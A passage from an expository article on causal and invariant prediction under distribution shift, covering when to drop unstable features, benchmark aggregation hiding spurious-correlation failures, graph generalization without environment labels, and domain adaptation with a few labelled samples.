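The two papers disagree less than it may seem, because Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and question whether its assumptions are realistic. They acknowledge that they may have missed some parents and that hidden variables may confound the rest. They add that effects often differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. In such cases the mechanism that determines the label changes, so even a complete list of the label's causes would not give a stable prediction.

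Machlanski and colleagues also mention that if a cause is measured with a lot of noise and an effect with little, the effect may be the better predictor even after its mechanism has changed somewhat.

### When dropping an unstable feature pays

How much an unstable feature must change before we should drop it is a matter of arithmetic. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome with a stable feature X and unstable features R. With a single unstable feature and simple coefficients, their model is

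Y = X + sR + noise

where X, R and the noise are independent with variance one. In training s = 1, so ordinary regression learns to predict X + R. A regression on X alone predicts X. If s has a different value in a new environment, their mean squared errors there are

1 + (1 − s)² with both features, and 1 + s² with X alone.

| s in the new environment | Error with X and R | Error with X alone |
|---|---|---|
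| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The relation has to lose half its strength before dropping R makes sense. Under a mild shift, to s = 0.8, dropping R raises the error by more than half. Under a full reversal, keeping R makes the error two and a half times as large. Machlanski and colleagues simulated the first and last rows and found the same pattern. (They call R non-causal, but if we read the equation structurally, R is a cause whose effect changes. The calculation depends only on which relation is stable.)

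The choice also depends on how likely a reversal is. If s becomes −1 with probability p and otherwise stays at 1, the expected error is 1 + 4p with both features and 2 with X alone. Dropping R therefore lowers the expected error if p is above one quarter. Someone who must guard against the worst case would drop R even if p were much smaller.

In practice we also have to find out which features are unstable. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for trained models. For each feature, the test replaces its values in one environment with values from a reference environment and measures how much the predictions change. If the change is equally large in every environment, the feature is classed as causal. On bicycle rental data, the test recovered six of the eight features the authors regarded as causal.

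However, the test is weakest for small shifts, because its signal scales with the fourth power of the shift. Halving the shift reduces the signal to a sixteenth. The test also assumes that the causes have the same distribution in every environment. In the bicycle data, the average temperature differed by 6 to 9 degrees between environments, so the test would tend to class temperature as spurious, although warm weather plausibly makes people cycle.

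### What a benchmark can reward

When researchers compare many models, those that are more accurate on data like the training data are often more accurate in new environments. This pattern is called accuracy on the line because the models lie close to a rising line when we plot one accuracy against the other.

In the last example, the regression on both features has the lower error in training, and it also has the lower error in the new environment if s stays above one half. On a benchmark with such a shift, a method that drops R will do worse, even if it correctly identifies R as unstable. Dropping R can lower the test error only if s falls below one half, in which case the regression on both features would do better in training but worse in the test.

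Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful, and that this explains both accuracy on the line and the success of ERM. If so, a high ERM score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well ERM would perform if those correlations reversed.

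However, a benchmark with a rising line may still be suitable. A better network may recognise both the animal and the background more accurately, which can raise its score in both environments even if ignoring the background would raise its score in the second environment further. The argument also does not show that harmful shifts are common in practice. If we kept only the benchmarks on which spurious correlations reverse, invariance methods would look better, but we would not know how often their users needed them. Nastl and Hardt therefore ask proponents of causal methods for real data sets on which the methods succeed. They mention some candidates, including predictions of hospital mortality before and after a hospital changes its information system.

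An average over a test set can also hide a reversal. Suppose one classifier follows the background, which matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs, and another follows the animal's shape, which is right 80% of the time everywhere. In the test set, nine tenths of the photographs come from places like those in the training data, and the rest from places where the backgrounds are reversed. The first classifier is right in

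0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases and so looks better than the second, although in the reversed places it is right only 10% of the time.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches test sets for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line fails. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search for exceptions will usually find some by chance, but the examples in these groups also had a recognisable meaning in common, so a user might well encounter such a group again.

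*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data together with nuisance features can also be enough to destroy the accuracy-on-the-line pattern. Colored MNIST has both, in the form of random label errors and a misleading colour.

### Larger pretrained models

Training a model on a wide enough range of data might make it unnecessary to look for causal or invariant features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. Their results with the larger network fit this hypothesis, but that network is small by current standards. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that training on very large data sets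 guarantees accuracy in deployment.

The calculation with s applies to large models too, because a bigger sample with the same correlations does not help if the relation reverses. Pretraining would help if it included environments where the relation differs, or if it made X easier to measure. We could not use a benchmark without harmful shifts to test whether a large model had become less dependent on R.

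### Graph data without environment labels

IRM also needs to know which environment each training example came from. Environment labels are often expensive when the inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, so researchers often have to construct artificial environments. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the causal part of each graph without using environments. The method assumes that this part varies less than the rest, as when a molecule's properties depend on a few common groups of atoms.

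They measure variation indirectly, by the strength of a network's internal activations. In their experiments, activations were weaker when the inputs differed from the training data, and weakened further as they randomly rewired more edges. Their method, IDG, therefore selects the part of the graph that produces the strongest activations. They report that IDG was more accurate than the best earlier methods on two widely used benchmarks.

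They also prove that the causal part varies least, but the proof assumes that changes of environment mainly affect the other parts. This assumption holds by design in one of their data sets, where the label depends on which of three small patterns appears in a larger, varying graph. It would be false in a case like Town 4, where the distribution of education, a cause of employment, changes. IDG's results therefore support selecting familiar parts of a graph when the causes are stable, but they don't show that the selected parts are causes in general.

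### A few labelled cases from the new environment

All of these comparisons assume that we train the model without labels from the new environment. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study what changes if we have a few. They give two reasons why invariant predictors often predict worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks. The available environments seldom determine which features are invariant, and a predictor restricted to invariant features may predict poorly in the particular environment where we want to use it.

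In their example, a doctor predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The mechanism for the first symptom differs in the new population, and the doctor doesn't know whether the mechanism for the second does too. The doctor can predict from the causes alone or from the causes and the second symptom. Including the second symptom is better if its mechanism stays the same. A few labelled patients from the new population can help the doctor decide.

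Kostin and colleagues train each candidate on the plentiful old data and split the labelled new data in half. The procedure has two steps:

1. Use the first half to train a new model from scratch, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If no candidate is left, use the new model.
2. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates, discard those that are far from the combination, and repeat until the set stops changing.

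For linear regression they prove that, up to a constant factor, the result is never worse than the guarantee for a model trained on the new data alone. It can also match the best candidate, provided that the old data are plentiful enough and that this candidate is close to the best possible predictor in the new environment. The number of labelled cases this takes is roughly

log(number of candidates) / Δ

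where Δ is the smallest difference in error, in the new environment, between the best candidate and any other. There must also be enough cases for the number of features, however large Δ is. Ordinary validation, which simply picks the candidate with the lowest error on the new data, may need a much larger difference. With 400 cases it may require a Δ of about 0.05, while their procedure requires about 0.0025, if we ignore constants and the number of candidates.

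They also prove that with two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better one. In the example with X and R, the formulas give errors that differ by 3 after a full reversal but by only 0.2 when s = 0.6. Causal knowledge is therefore easiest to use after a large shift. After a small shift, we may need many labelled cases to identify the better candidate, but choosing the worse one adds little error.
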